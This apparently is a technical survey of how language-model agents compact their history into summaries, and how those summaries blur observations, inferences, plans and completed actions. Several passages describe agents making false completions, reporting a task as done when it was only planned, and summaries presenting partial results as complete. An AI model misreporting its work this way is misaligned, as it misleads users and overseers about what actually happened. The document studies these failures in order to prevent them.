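# Keeping facts, inferences, plans and completed actions apart in the memory of language-model agents

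## How an agent comes to depend on its own summary

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. Companies use them to repair software, search the web and handle office work such as email and accounts. One task can take hundreds of calls, and the model retains nothing from one call to the next, so each time the program has to send, as text, whatever information the model needs about the work so far.

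On a short task, an agent can work from the complete history. On a long one, it often works from a summary written by a model and treats that summary as if it were the history. The summary combines what the agent's tools returned, what the agent concluded from those results, what it planned to do next and what it had already done. An agent that mistakes one of these for another may pay a bill twice, or report a job as finished when it had only planned it.

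### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or searching the web. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool call.

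Suppose a small firm has an agent that chases late payments. The agent requests the open invoices from the accounting system, which returns invoice 1042, three weeks overdue. The agent guesses that the client has forgotten the bill, so it plans to email a reminder. It then calls the email tool, and the mail server accepts the message.

Each of these steps leaves a different kind of entry in the agent's record. The unpaid status is an *observation*, something the environment returned to the agent, tied to a source and a time. The guess about the forgetful client is an *inference*, a conclusion not stated outright in any observation. The intention to email is a *plan entry*, an action the agent intends to take but has not yet issued. The sent email is a *side effect*, a change outside the agent. The stored account of that change is an *effect record*, which covers what the agent requested,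 whether the request went out, and what the agent knows of the outcome.

While the whole history is in the prompt, the entries are easy to tell apart. Codex stores the model's reasoning, each tool call and each tool output as separate items with a type label, and an identifier links each output to its call. The order of the items also helps, since a plan to send an email comes before the tool call to send it, and the mail server's response comes after.

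Even the full history has one weak spot, at the end. Bolin says every turn closes with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", that signals the agent's work is complete. The loop itself doesn't compare this message with the files on the disk.

### Context, stored memory and the environment

Information about invoice 1042 can sit in three places, and much of the trouble with summaries comes from treating them as one.

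The *working context* is the text that the model receives in a call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "context" for this same input. *Stored memory* is whatever the program keeps outside the context, such as a transcript on disk, a notes file or a database. It influences the model only when the program copies some of it into the context. The *environment's state* is the mailbox, the ledger and the files themselves.

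A survey of the field, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, gives this separation a formal shape. The environment has a state s, which changes with each action. The agent receives an observation o, which depends on s and on the part of the history visible to the agent. It then chooses its next action as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), m is what it has retrieved from memory and Q is the task. The state s is not among the inputs. The agent acts on what it last observed and what it has stored, and either may be out of date.

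So the context can differ from what happened without any warning. It may no longer contain the email call for a reminder that the mail server accepted, or it may contain a line about a reminder that never went out. A new tool call, such as one that lists the sent folder, would reveal the mismatch, but the agent needs some reason to make it.

### Why agents compact

*Compaction* means replacing an agent's older history with a shorter text from which the agent continues. The most obvious reason to compact is the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can process in one call. The limit covers both input and output, as Bolin points out, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn can exhaust it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, but agents with large windows still compact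 for reasons of cost and quality.

The cost arises because the program resends the whole history at every call, so the total text sent over a session grows roughly with the square of its length. Caching reduces the cost by letting the provider reuse its earlier computation when the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, but the totals remain large. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total presumably counts the resent history each time.

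Models also tend to reason less well as their input grows, an effect researchers call context rot, so the usable limit (the *effective context window*) is often well below the official one. Li and colleagues attribute part of context rot to leftovers, such as an early mistake or an abandoned search result, that keep influencing what the model writes.

In their experiment, compaction both helped and hurt. They had a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, work on olympiad-level mathematics and summarise its work at fixed intervals. Accuracy rose from 38.9% without summaries to 41.4% with them, but the runs with summaries also used nearly three times as many tokens, so the gain cannot all be credited to the summaries. Across twelve rounds of summarising, the model's answer went from wrong to correct 1,486 times and from correct to wrong 1,009 times. Mathematics with a small model is quite different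 from chasing invoices, but the result shows that summarising can do a lot of damage even when accuracy rises overall.

Compaction doesn't always save money either. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. With compaction, the agent took an average of 18.6 steps per task, compared with 12.1 with the full history, and used 16.1% more tokens. Min and Chen set the compaction threshold very low, at 4,096 tokens, so that compaction would occur within each task. An agent with a normal window would compact far less often.

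### One compaction, step by step

Min and Chen supply a convenient notation. Just before compaction number t, the context has four parts:

- P, the fixed prompt, which contains the system instructions and the task. The program never compresses it.
- M(t−1), the previous summary. At the first compaction there is none.
- H(t), the span of history since the last compaction.
- R(t), the most recent interaction, which the program keeps word for word.

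The process starts when the token count passes a threshold. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, the default is 150,000 tokens. The program then gives all four parts to a *summariser*, the model that writes the summary, which is frequently the same model that runs the agent. The summariser produces M(t), and M(t) takes the place of both M(t−1) and H(t). The agent continues from

P + M(t) + R(t)

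and from nothing else. In the invoice task, P still contains the instruction to chase late payments, and R might be the agent's look at the next overdue account. Everything about invoice 1042 was in H. What the agent now has on that subject is whatever the summariser wrote.

Developers typically ask the summariser to put all kinds of entry into a single text. Anthropic's default prompt requests anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." In *CompactionRL* (2026), a method for training agents to work through compaction, summaries should cover the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. These are sensible contents for a handover note, but such a prompt does not by itself require the summariser to mark what kind of entry each sentence is.

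*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same things. It also reports that, across four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, the length of the summary hardly depends on the length of the input or the wording of the prompt. A longer history is therefore summarized in less detail, and the words that show an entry's status ("probably", "not yet", "the server confirmed") are short and easy to lose.

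Suppose M(t) contains the line "Invoice 1042: reminder to client." The line could be the inference (the client has forgotten and needs a reminder), the plan entry (send one) or the effect record (the agent sent one). If the agent did send the reminder and now reads the line as a plan, the client gets a second email. If the agent had only planned the reminder and reads the line as an effect record, nobody reminds the client and the agent reports the invoice as dealt with, which is a *false completion*. If the line was only an inference and the agent reads it as a plan, the agent sends a reminder it never decided to send, perhaps to a client who is withholding payment over a dispute. In the full history, the type labels and the order of events ruled out these misreadings, but the summary omits both.

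Some forms of compaction carry more of this risk than others. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish *selection*, where the program keeps some items and drops others, from *generation*, where a model writes new text. The evaluation framework Inspect offers both. Its documentation, UK AISI's *Compaction*, lists trimming the message history and removing old tool results alongside summarising. Selection can drop the mail server's answer, and the agent may then send the email again, but every item it keeps was already in the history. Generation can also introduce a statement that appears nowhere in the history.

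Codex now replaces the old conversation with an encrypted item from OpenAI's servers. According to Bolin, this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Developers cannot read the item, so they cannot check it entry by entry as they could a written summary.

### From one summary to the next

The program could avoid relying on M(t) by summarising the stored transcript afresh at every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary, each summary would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and take about 26 minutes to write. Most deployed agents therefore keep the transcript in storage and carry only the compacted text forward.

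An error in one summary can carry over into the next. At compaction t+1 the summariser receives P, M(t), the new span H(t+1) and the latest interaction, but not H(t). If M(t) records the reminder as sent when the agent had only planned to send it, the evidence that would correct the mistake is in earlier history that the summariser no longer receives. M(t+1) can then repeat the mistake unless something in the new span contradicts it.

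A false entry may even look better supported over time. Min and Chen call an entry unsupported when neither an environment output nor the previous summary establishes its content. The definition has to include the previous summary because a true observation from early in the task may survive only there. But this also means that once a false entry has passed through one compaction, the previous summary counts as support for it.

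Errors are copied from one summary to the next less often than one might fear. Min and Chen followed the entries listed under decisions and open to-dos through 667 summaries by OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. Only 20.5% of the unsupported entries reappeared in the following summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. OpenClaw's prompt encourages this turnover because it includes an instruction to "re-distill" the old summary and prune stale detail. Supported entries in the same sections reappeared at nearly the same rate, 22.6%, so the low figure is no sign that the summariser was catching mistakes. Min and Chen also matched entries by similarity of wording, so an error that came back in different words would have counted as gone.

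Even a short-lived error can matter. In *Slipstream* (2026), which tested two open models on coding and web-browsing tasks, between 88% and 100% of the summary errors that affected the agent's behaviour first did so within three steps. Once the agent has acted on an error, correcting the summary does not undo the consequences. Suppose the agent sends the second reminder and the mail server accepts it. That acceptance enters the new history as a genuine observation. Even if the next summariser reports it accurately, the client has still received two emails.

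Tirmazi and colleagues argue that repeated compaction can only discard more of the original information, and Codex warns users that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate. The effect on task results varies widely. In the AppWorld experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, compaction at 4,096 tokens lowered the average success rate from 84.1% to 76.8%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found almost no change in task scores for two models with million-token windows when it forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The models and tasks differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. The effect probably also depends on how easily the agent can recover what a summary has lost. A coding agent can reread a file or rerun a test, and often does so anyway in the course of its work. The invoice agent could check the sent folder,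 but it has little reason to do so when its summary lists the reminder as still to do.

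## The four kinds of entry and the rules for changing them

An agent should respond differently to a summary line such as "Invoice 1042: reminder to client" depending on whether it is an inference, a plan entry or an effect record. The kinds of entry also differ in what can make them wrong, how they go out of date and who may change them.

| Kind | Source | What makes it wrong | How it goes out of date | Who may change it |
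|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The environment, usually through a tool output | A faulty tool or a bad copy | The world changes, though the entry stays true of its moment | Nobody; the program adds newer observations beside it |
| Inference | The agent or the summariser | False evidence, or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | An observation behind it no longer holds | The agent, on the basis of evidence |
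| Plan entry | The agent, sometimes at the user's request | Nobody made the plan, or the action would not serve the goal | The goal is met, the action becomes impossible or priorities change | The agent or the user, at will |
| Effect record | The program's log of the call and the receiver's reply | The action never went out, or had a different outcome | The action stays done, though someone may later reverse its result | The program adds what it learns of the outcome; nobody deletes the entry |

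An observation should stay in the record as the tool returned it. "At 09:02 the accounting system listed invoice 1042 as unpaid" remains true even if the client pays at 09:05. If a summariser leaves out the time and writes "Invoice 1042 is unpaid", the entry becomes false once the client pays, and the agent can no longer tell how old the information is.

An inference can be wrong even when the evidence for it is right. For example, the client may not have forgotten the invoice, even though it is unpaid. If the observation behind an inference no longer holds, the agent has to reconsider the inference too, which researchers call truth maintenance.

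A plan entry describes nothing that has happened outside the agent, so the agent can drop it without anyone else noticing. A side effect, such as a sent email, is permanent. The agent can send an apology, and a firm that paid twice can ask for a refund, but these are new side effects that compensate for the first, and each needs its own effect record. Deleting the old effect record would not undo the action, and the agent would no longer know what it had done.

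### Which changes the record should allow

These differences limit how an entry may change.

| From | To | Evidence the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | Superseded observation | A newer observation of the same thing |
| Inference | Established | An observation that states what the agent had only concluded |
| Inference | Withdrawn | An observation that contradicts it or removes its grounds |
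| Plan entry | Dropped | A decision by the agent or the user |
| Plan entry | Issued action | The program's own record of the tool call |
| Issued action | Completed effect | The receiver's confirmation, or a later observation of the result |
| Completed effect | Compensated effect | A second effect record, with its own confirmation |

If the receiver never confirms an issued action, the agent should treat the outcome as unknown. The table has no row that leads directly from a plan entry to a completed effect, because that step produces false completions. It also has no row from an inference to a plan entry. An agent may decide to email a client because it thinks the client forgot, but the decision is a new entry, and the guess stays recorded as an inference.

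The rule for inferences is easy to break, because adding one word to a text record is enough. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools for editing their own notes. Two of the tools' usage examples start from the same note, a hypothesis that caching is the bottleneck in a program. One edit adds "(confirmed)" along with new evidence, a profiler reading that puts 45% of the running time in the cache layer, while the other adds "(confirmed)" without any evidence. The tools would accept both edits, because they check whether the old text matches and how often it occurs, but not the grounds for the change.

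Even the better-supported edit is borderline. The profiler's 45% reading is an observation, but concluding that the cache is the bottleneck takes a further step. A careful record would store the reading as an observation and keep the hypothesis as an inference, now with better support. The hypothesis should not gain support merely because an earlier summary contained it.

### A small typed record

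A program can maintain these distinctions in a typed record, where every entry has a declared kind. The record below is an invented example for the invoice task.

| No. | Kind | Content | Source | Time | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | Invoice 1042 unpaid, three weeks overdue | Accounting system | 09:02 | – | Current |
| 2 | Inference | The client has forgotten the invoice | Agent | 09:03 | 1 | Not established |
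| 3 | Plan entry | Email the client a reminder | Agent | 09:03 | 1, 2 | Issued |
| 4 | Effect record | Reminder email to the client | Email tool | 09:04 | 3 | Confirmed by the mail server |

Suppose that at 11:00 the client writes that it is withholding payment because half the delivery was missing. The program adds the message as entry 5, an observation, and the agent withdraws entry 2. If entry 3 were still waiting, the agent would probably drop it. Entry 4 stays unchanged, although the reason for sending the email no longer applies. The "depends on" field therefore has to work differently for different kinds of entry. It lists the grounds for an inference, which must be withdrawn if those grounds no longer hold, but it only gives the history of an effect record.

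For entry 4, the agent has confirmation only that the mail server accepted a message. "The client has read the reminder" would be a new inference, and the agent would need a reply from the client to establish it.

### Preconditions and effects in STRIPS

Researchers worked on several of these problems long before language models existed. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot that moves around rooms and pushes boxes. The program's *world model* is a set of logical sentences, such as AT(B1, a) for "box B1 is at place a" and ATR(a) for "the robot is at place a". Each *operator* represents something the robot can do, and the program plans by searching for a sequence of operators that turns the current world model into one in which the goal holds.

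An operator has a name, preconditions and effects. The preconditions must hold in the world model before the operator applies. To push a box away from a place, for instance, the robot and the box must both be there. The effects consist of a *delete list* and an *add list*. If M is the old world model, D the sentences that the delete list removes and A the sentences that the add list supplies, the new model is

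M′ = (M − D) ∪ A

When the robot goes from a to b, the delete list D contains ATR(a) and the add list A contains ATR(b). The invoice agent's operator for sending a reminder might have "the invoice is unpaid" as a precondition and "the client has been sent a reminder" on its add list.

The operator removes every sentence that the program can no longer guarantee, sometimes including one that is still true, and keeps all the others. Keeping the others by default was an answer to the *frame problem*, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a special axiom for each relation that an operator did not affect, and might then have to prove after every move of the robot that a box had not moved.

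Nilsson and Fikes also had a rule for inferences. If, for example, the program derives from the positions of two boxes that box B1 is next to box B2, it stores that conclusion with the position sentences it depends on. Before using the conclusion, it checks that those sentences are still in the model. This is an early form of the "depends on" field in the illustration.

They also warned readers not to confuse *applying* an operator, which is a step in planning, with *executing* the routine behind it, which moves the robot. But the sentence on the add list, ATR(b), is the same whether the robot has arrived at b or the program is only working out what would happen if it went there. The planner can keep these hypothetical models apart from its description of the present because it explores them in a search tree. A summary has no such separation, so "Client has been sent a reminder" could be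 a report of a completed action or the expected result of step three of a plan.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

STRIPS finds a plan, but an agent also needs a rule for when to keep the plan and when to give it up. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model supplies one. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991) formalized elements of this theory in a logic that gives intention equal status with belief and desire.

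In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave a practical argument for separating beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent in a changing environment needs *beliefs*, its information about the likely state of the world, because no single look at the environment reveals everything. It also needs *desires*, which represent its objectives. If it reconsidered its choice of action after every change, it would spend too much time deliberating, but if it never reconsidered, it might carry on with an action that no longer made sense. So it stores its current choice as an *intention* and reconsiders only when something significant happens.

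In their architecture, beliefs, desires and intentions are three separate data structures, and a program runs the same loop over and over:

1. It reads new events and generates options.
2. It selects some options and adds them to the intentions.
3. It executes an action if an intention calls for one now.
4. It collects new external events.
5. It drops the desires and intentions that have succeeded, and then those that have become impossible.

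Plan entries in a summary need something like the last step. Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by how readily they drop a commitment. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the commitment. A *single-minded* agent accepts changes to its beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, and an *open-minded* agent does the same for changes to its desires as well. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then in trials with live radar data at Sydney airport, the landing scheduler was single-minded. Even if the wind changed, it kept its landing sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its arrival time.

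Rao and Georgeff apply commitment only to intentions because, as they put it, an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. An agent can decide to stop chasing an invoice, but it can't decide that the client has paid. They also cite the requirement that an agent's beliefs and intentions must be consistent but need not be complete. An agent that intends to email a reminder should not believe that sending it is impossible, but it need not believe that the email will go out. The intention alone is therefore not enough reason to record the email as sent.

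A plan entry corresponds to an intention, such as a decision to phone this client tomorrow. In BDI systems, "plan" instead means a stored recipe, such as "To chase a late payer, email first and then phone." Rao and Georgeff treat these recipes as a special form of belief, and a recipe leads to an intention only when the agent adopts it.

BDI does not include an effect record. The loop drops an intention once it has succeeded, and the practical version of the architecture explicitly represents only beliefs about the current state of the world. That suits an airport, where the radar keeps showing where the aircraft are. But nothing the invoice agent normally checks shows that an email was sent, so once the plan entry is gone, the agent could learn why only from an effect record. The architecture also treats each action as atomic, so it has no stage for a request that the program has sent but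 whose outcome it doesn't yet know.

### When a model writes the entries in prose

A language-model agent can adopt the rules from this older work, but it doesn't get the same guarantees. In STRIPS, a theorem prover checks the preconditions, and the add and delete lists determine what changes. In the BDI systems, according to Rao (1996), programmers tended to implement the three attitudes as data structures because reasoning in the full logics was too complex. In both cases, program code controlled where each item was stored. A summariser writes sentences instead, and nothing stops it from writing "paid" in one paragraph and leaving "unpaid" in another.

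Compaction removes from the context anything the summariser does not mention. This also reverses the frame convention of STRIPS, in which anything an operator does not mention stays in the world model.

Baldelli and colleagues compared small edits, which leave the rest of an agent's memory alone, with a complete rewrite at each turn. The agent played Hangman as the player who picks the secret word. When a fixed procedure updated the memory after each turn, complete rewriting did at least as well as either kind of small edit with all four models tested. With GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the agent kept consistently to one secret word in 76% of games when it rewrote its memory, 56% when it appended and deleted lines, and 30% when it patched the text. But the memories were mostly under 100 tokens long, and the test came after only four turns. A model can restate a few lines with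 little trouble, so the result may well not hold for a summary of many pages.

Labels written by a model can also be wrong. If a summariser mistakes its own guess for a tool output, it will label the guess an observation, which makes the mistake more convincing. The program can prevent some of these errors because it made the tool calls and received the outputs. It can use its own log to fill in the kind, source and time of observations and effect records, where a wrong label would do the most harm and the model's judgement is least needed. The model then labels only the inferences and plan entries.

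### Two formats in use

The memory in the Hangman experiments has three sections. "Goals and Plans" holds the current goal, subgoals and next steps. "Facts and Knowledge" holds stable facts about the user, the environment or the domain, with brief summaries of relevant information. "Active Notes" holds immediate observations, hypotheses and intermediate reasoning that may affect the next decisions.

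The first section matches plan entries fairly well. The other two divide material by how long it is likely to matter, so either can contain observations and inferences. Baldelli and colleagues originally described the third section as a place for inferences, but they instructed the models to put observations there too. No section is for completed effects. An invoice agent with this memory could file "reminder sent" as a fact or as a note, or it could leave the reminder under "Goals and Plans" after sending it.

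In one published example, an agent playing Hangman lists its secret word, "planet", under "Facts and Knowledge". The agent made the word up rather than getting it from a tool, and it is a fact only because the rules of the game let the agent choose. This is harmless in Hangman, and even the point of the exercise, but in an accounting task the same practice would put the agent's own decisions next to figures from the ledger.

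The layout worked in the game. With GPT-OSS 120B, the agent that rewrote its memory kept to one secret word in 98% of 50 games, compared with 12% for the same model without a private memory. But the game involves no payments or emails, so these scores don't measure whether an agent with such a memory would confuse plans with completed actions.

Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, used a much stricter format for an agent that does chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. The agent's tracked state is the tuple

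b = ⟨ℓ, h, C, Π⟩

where ℓ is the agent's location, h is what it holds, C records which containers are open or closed, and Π gives the place where the agent last observed each object. After each step the program computes the new state from the old state, the last action and the new observation. It uses fixed text patterns for this and makes no call to a language model. When the agent successfully picks up an apple, for example, the program sets h to that apple.

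A published run shows the kind of wrong guess this keeps out of memory. The agent, which has to put a hot apple in the fridge, tries to open the fridge from the middle of the room, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens." The agent concludes that the fridge must already be open. It tries to take an apple from it, gets the same response, and concludes that the apple isn't there. Seven steps after its first attempt, it walks to the fridge and finds it closed. Under the rules in Yuan and colleagues, an agent can open something only when standing next to it, which presumably explains the first failure. A summariser could easily have recorded the wrong guess as "fridge is open". The tuple's updates come from the observation text, so the agent's reasoning can't change it directly.

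The tuple also leaves out outcomes such as "heated" because, according to Yuan and colleagues, no later action has "heated" as a precondition and it matters only for the reward at the end. Yet their rule manual, which lists preconditions and effects much as STRIPS does, includes "heated" among the effects of the heat command. In the apple task, the tuple records the same state just before and just after heating, with the agent at the microwave and the apple in its hand. From the tuple alone, an agent could not tell whether the apple was hot, so it might heat the apple twice or put it in the fridge cold and consider the job done.

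RPMS has other ways to tell, because its prompt also contains the action history and the current subgoal. After compaction, an agent could no longer count on that history. When Yuan and colleagues adapted the system to ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments such as boiling and melting things, they added flags for changes of state, such as water turning to gas, and a pointer to the agent's progress. So a record that lets an agent choose a valid next action may not be enough to tell whether the task is finished.

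The full RPMS system raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 35.8% to 59.7% on 134 unseen household tasks. The system also adds written rules and stored experience, so how much the tuple contributed is unknown. The closest thing to a separate test was switching off a filter that uses the tuple to discard past experience recorded in a different situation, for instance when the agent was holding something but its hand is now empty. This lowered the success rate by 6.0 percentage points, or about eight tasks, which suggests the filter helps, though part of the drop could be chance.

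### Why "episodic" and "semantic" do not settle the question

Many designers divide an agent's memory into categories from psychology. *Episodic* memory holds particular events, *semantic* memory holds general knowledge, and *procedural* memory holds ways of doing things. CoALA, a 2023 framework for language agents, uses this division, as Baldelli and colleagues note. The division helps designers decide what to store, how long to keep it and when to retrieve it, but each of the three categories can contain entries of several kinds.

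An episodic memory of one morning's work might include an observation (the mail server's answer), an inference (that the client had forgotten), a plan entry (the decision to phone on Tuesday) and an effect record (the email the agent sent). A semantic entry such as "this client pays late" could come from a credit report or from the agent's own generalisation after two late invoices. A procedural entry gives the steps for a task but does not show whether the agent has decided to follow them or has already done so.

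The memory that Yuan and colleagues call episodic mixes different kinds of entry. After practice on 140 tasks, it held 233 entries: 64 successful action sequences, 157 lessons from failures and 12 "verified schemas", which are templates for an action with its preconditions and effects. One lesson records an attempt to take a potato from a countertop, the response "Nothing happens." and a corrective rule that the agent must be at the location and the container must be open. The attempt and the response are events, but the rule is an inference, and half of it doesn't apply because a countertop has no door. One schema, for cooling an object in the fridge, has a confidence of 1.0 based on a single success.

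Hu and colleagues find the older vocabulary confusing and propose a different division, into factual, experiential and working memory. Factual memory is knowledge from the agent's interactions with users and the environment, experiential memory improves its problem-solving, and working memory serves the task at hand. These too are purposes. In their formal account, whatever the agent produces at a step, including tool outputs, reasoning traces, partial plans and evaluations of its own work, goes through one operation that selects what to keep:

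M′ = F(M, φ)

Here M is the memory so far, φ is the new material, and F is the selection. The account imposes no internal structure on M, so a system can fit it and still store a tool output and a guess as two sentences of the same form. To keep them apart, designers must also assign each entry a kind, whichever memory it goes into.

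## How summaries mix observations with the summariser's reasoning

Most summarisers have instructions to condense the agent's history, record decisions and list what the agent should do next. Min and Chen surveyed these instructions, measured how much of the resulting text had a source, and traced failed tasks to individual summary entries.

### What developers ask the summariser to write

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 call for decisions or next steps, with 18 calling for the decisions made so far, 17 for the remaining work, and 14 for both. Codex's prompt includes the line "What remains to be done (clear next steps)", and Google's Gemini CLI prompt includes "The current plan and the IMMEDIATE next step". Six of the other eight prompts are so general that they don't mention facts, decisions,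 plans or the user's goals. So 21 of the 23 prompts that call for facts also call for decisions or plans.

The survey leaves out systems whose prompts are not public, including Claude Code. *Context Compaction Research*, by the developer badlogic (2025), reproduces an unofficial copy of the Claude Code prompt, which also lists next steps. Inspect's default prompt does too, according to UK AISI's documentation. Min and Chen examined a version of Hermes, an open-source agent, and found no request for plans, but Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching* shows a summary template with a "Next Steps" heading. Adding plans for Hermes would not change the total of 21, which already includes it because it requests decisions.

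A summariser can copy file paths from tool outputs, but it usually can't copy next steps, because tool outputs rarely contain them. If the agent stated a plan shortly before compaction, the summariser can repeat it. Otherwise the summariser has to compare the user's request with the work so far, decide what is missing and choose what should come next. For the invoice agent, that could mean deciding that invoice 1042 now needs a phone call, which the agent may never have considered. The summariser is then doing new planning during compaction, and it can't check the ledger first.

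Some developers warn the agent about this mixing. In badlogic's copy, Codex presents the summary to the next model as "a summary of its thinking process". Hermes includes an instruction to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". But each warning covers the whole summary, so it doesn't help the agent tell a copied tool output from a guess.

### How much of a summary has a source

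Min and Chen then looked closely at OpenClaw, which prompts the summariser for a "compact, factual summary" under five headings. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summariser, and ran the agent three times on each of 90 AppWorld training tasks. The 270 runs produced 667 summaries containing 26,881 entries.

To label that many entries, they used Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. They asked it whether each entry contained information from an environment output or the previous summary, rather than only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. They counted an entry as unsupported if the probability was below 0.5.

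| Heading | What belongs there | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | IDs, file paths, dates and other literal values | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints/Rules | Limits the agent has to respect | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | Choices made during the work | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open TODOs | Remaining work | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user asks | Requests not yet resolved | 1,384 | 86.1% |

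Overall, 17.9% of entries are unsupported, but more than half of all entries are identifiers, which the summariser mostly copies. To-dos and pending asks make up only 15% of entries but about 61% of the unsupported ones.

The headings separate some kinds of entry. An agent that reads "phone the client" under "Open TODOs" can tell that the call is a plan entry, but not whether the user, the agent or the summariser suggested it. No heading covers effect records, so a record that the mail server accepted a reminder might end up under "Decisions", or the message's ID might appear under "Exact identifiers" with no account of what happened to the message.

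The 86.1% for pending user asks results largely from OpenClaw's design. After the summariser finishes, the program puts the user's task first under that heading, so 667 of the 1,384 entries are copies of the task. The task stays in the context after compaction, so Min and Chen don't count it as a source, and a word-for-word copy of it can therefore count as unsupported.

The figure for to-dos also needs care, because a plan describes something that hasn't happened yet. An observation can give a reason for phoning the client, but it can't show that phoning is the right next step. Min and Chen also don't count the agent's own messages as a source, so if the agent wrote "I'll phone on Tuesday" and the summariser copied this accurately, the entry would still be unsupported by their definition. Their figures therefore combine plans that the agent made with plans that the summariser invented. The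 difference matters because the agent has already reasoned about the first kind but not the second.

Min and Chen describe their shares as upper bounds, because Jev often misses a source that exists. They checked Jev against language-model annotators' labels for 300 entries, half from "Decisions" and half from "Open TODOs". When Jev found a source, the labels agreed 96.9% of the time, but it found one for only 64.2% of the entries that the annotators labelled as having one.

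Min and Chen don't give the annotators' overall count, but their other percentages imply that the annotators found about 18% of the sample unsupported, while Jev's rates for the two headings average 44%. The annotators probably accepted a to-do more readily when a tool output showed that something remained to be done, whereas Jev's question excluded entries that were only plans. By the annotators' judgements, the share of reasoning in these summaries that lacks a source is less than half what the headline figures suggest.

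### New reasoning at each compaction

Few unsupported entries carry over from one summary to the next, but the average number per summary falls only slightly. Under "Decisions" and "Open TODOs", the first summary of a run contains 4.3 unsupported entries on average, the second 3.9 and later ones 3.8. Min and Chen conclude that the summariser writes new unsupported reasoning each time, so they run their filter at every compaction.

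Most of the entries seem to be new, but the summariser may not have invented them. An agent in the middle of a task usually has a few things left to do, and it makes new plans as it finishes old ones. A summariser that copied the agent's latest plans each time could produce the same steady count.

The *share* of unsupported entries under these two headings falls from 54.9% in the first summary to 39.6% in the second and 29.6% in later ones. It falls because the number of supported entries grows from roughly 3.5 to 9 per summary, while the number of unsupported ones stays about the same. Part of this growth is presumably real, because the agent has seen more tool outputs by then, but some of it may come from counting the previous summary as a source.

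Suppose the first summary of the invoice task includes "Decision: treat the client as forgetful, not unwilling to pay." No tool output contains this claim, so the entry is unsupported. If the summariser copies the line into the next summary, the judge can count it as supported because it appears in the previous one, although the agent has learnt nothing new about the client.

Min and Chen don't report how often this happens. With about four unsupported entries per summary and a fifth of them reappearing, just under one per summary could gain support in this way. The number could be higher, because their matching misses entries that the summariser rewords, or lower, because Jev may still reject a copied entry that contains only a plan. To rule the problem out, the record would have to keep each entry's original source, so that a judge could trace the line about the client back to a guess.

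### Tracing failed runs to summary entries

An unsupported entry does no harm if the agent ignores it or if it happens to be right. To see what effect the entries had, Min and Chen examined the 44 runs that failed. They excluded nine of these because the benchmark's reference solution mistakenly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes.

For each remaining run, language-model annotators traced the failed evaluation check back to the action that caused it. They then judged whether that action carried out a summary entry, and whether the environment outputs before the compaction supported the entry. In 29 of the 35 runs, the action carried out an entry. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in the outputs, 3 contradicted an output, and 4 were supported.

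| Pattern | Failed runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten constraint | 15 | The summary restated the task with a different meaning |
| Invented deliverable | 5 | The summary told the agent to report a result that the task didn't call for |
| Contradicted state | 3 | The summary included a statement that a tool output refuted |
| Other summary entry | 6 | The summary carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete |
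| Unrelated to the summary | 6 | The failing action didn't carry out any entry |

One of the rewritten constraints involved a list of movies. The user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request", so the agent needed to know which titles Leslie had asked for. The agent found a note with a list of titles, and at compaction the summariser recorded the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The agent then sent every title in the note, including ones Leslie hadn't asked for, and failed the task.

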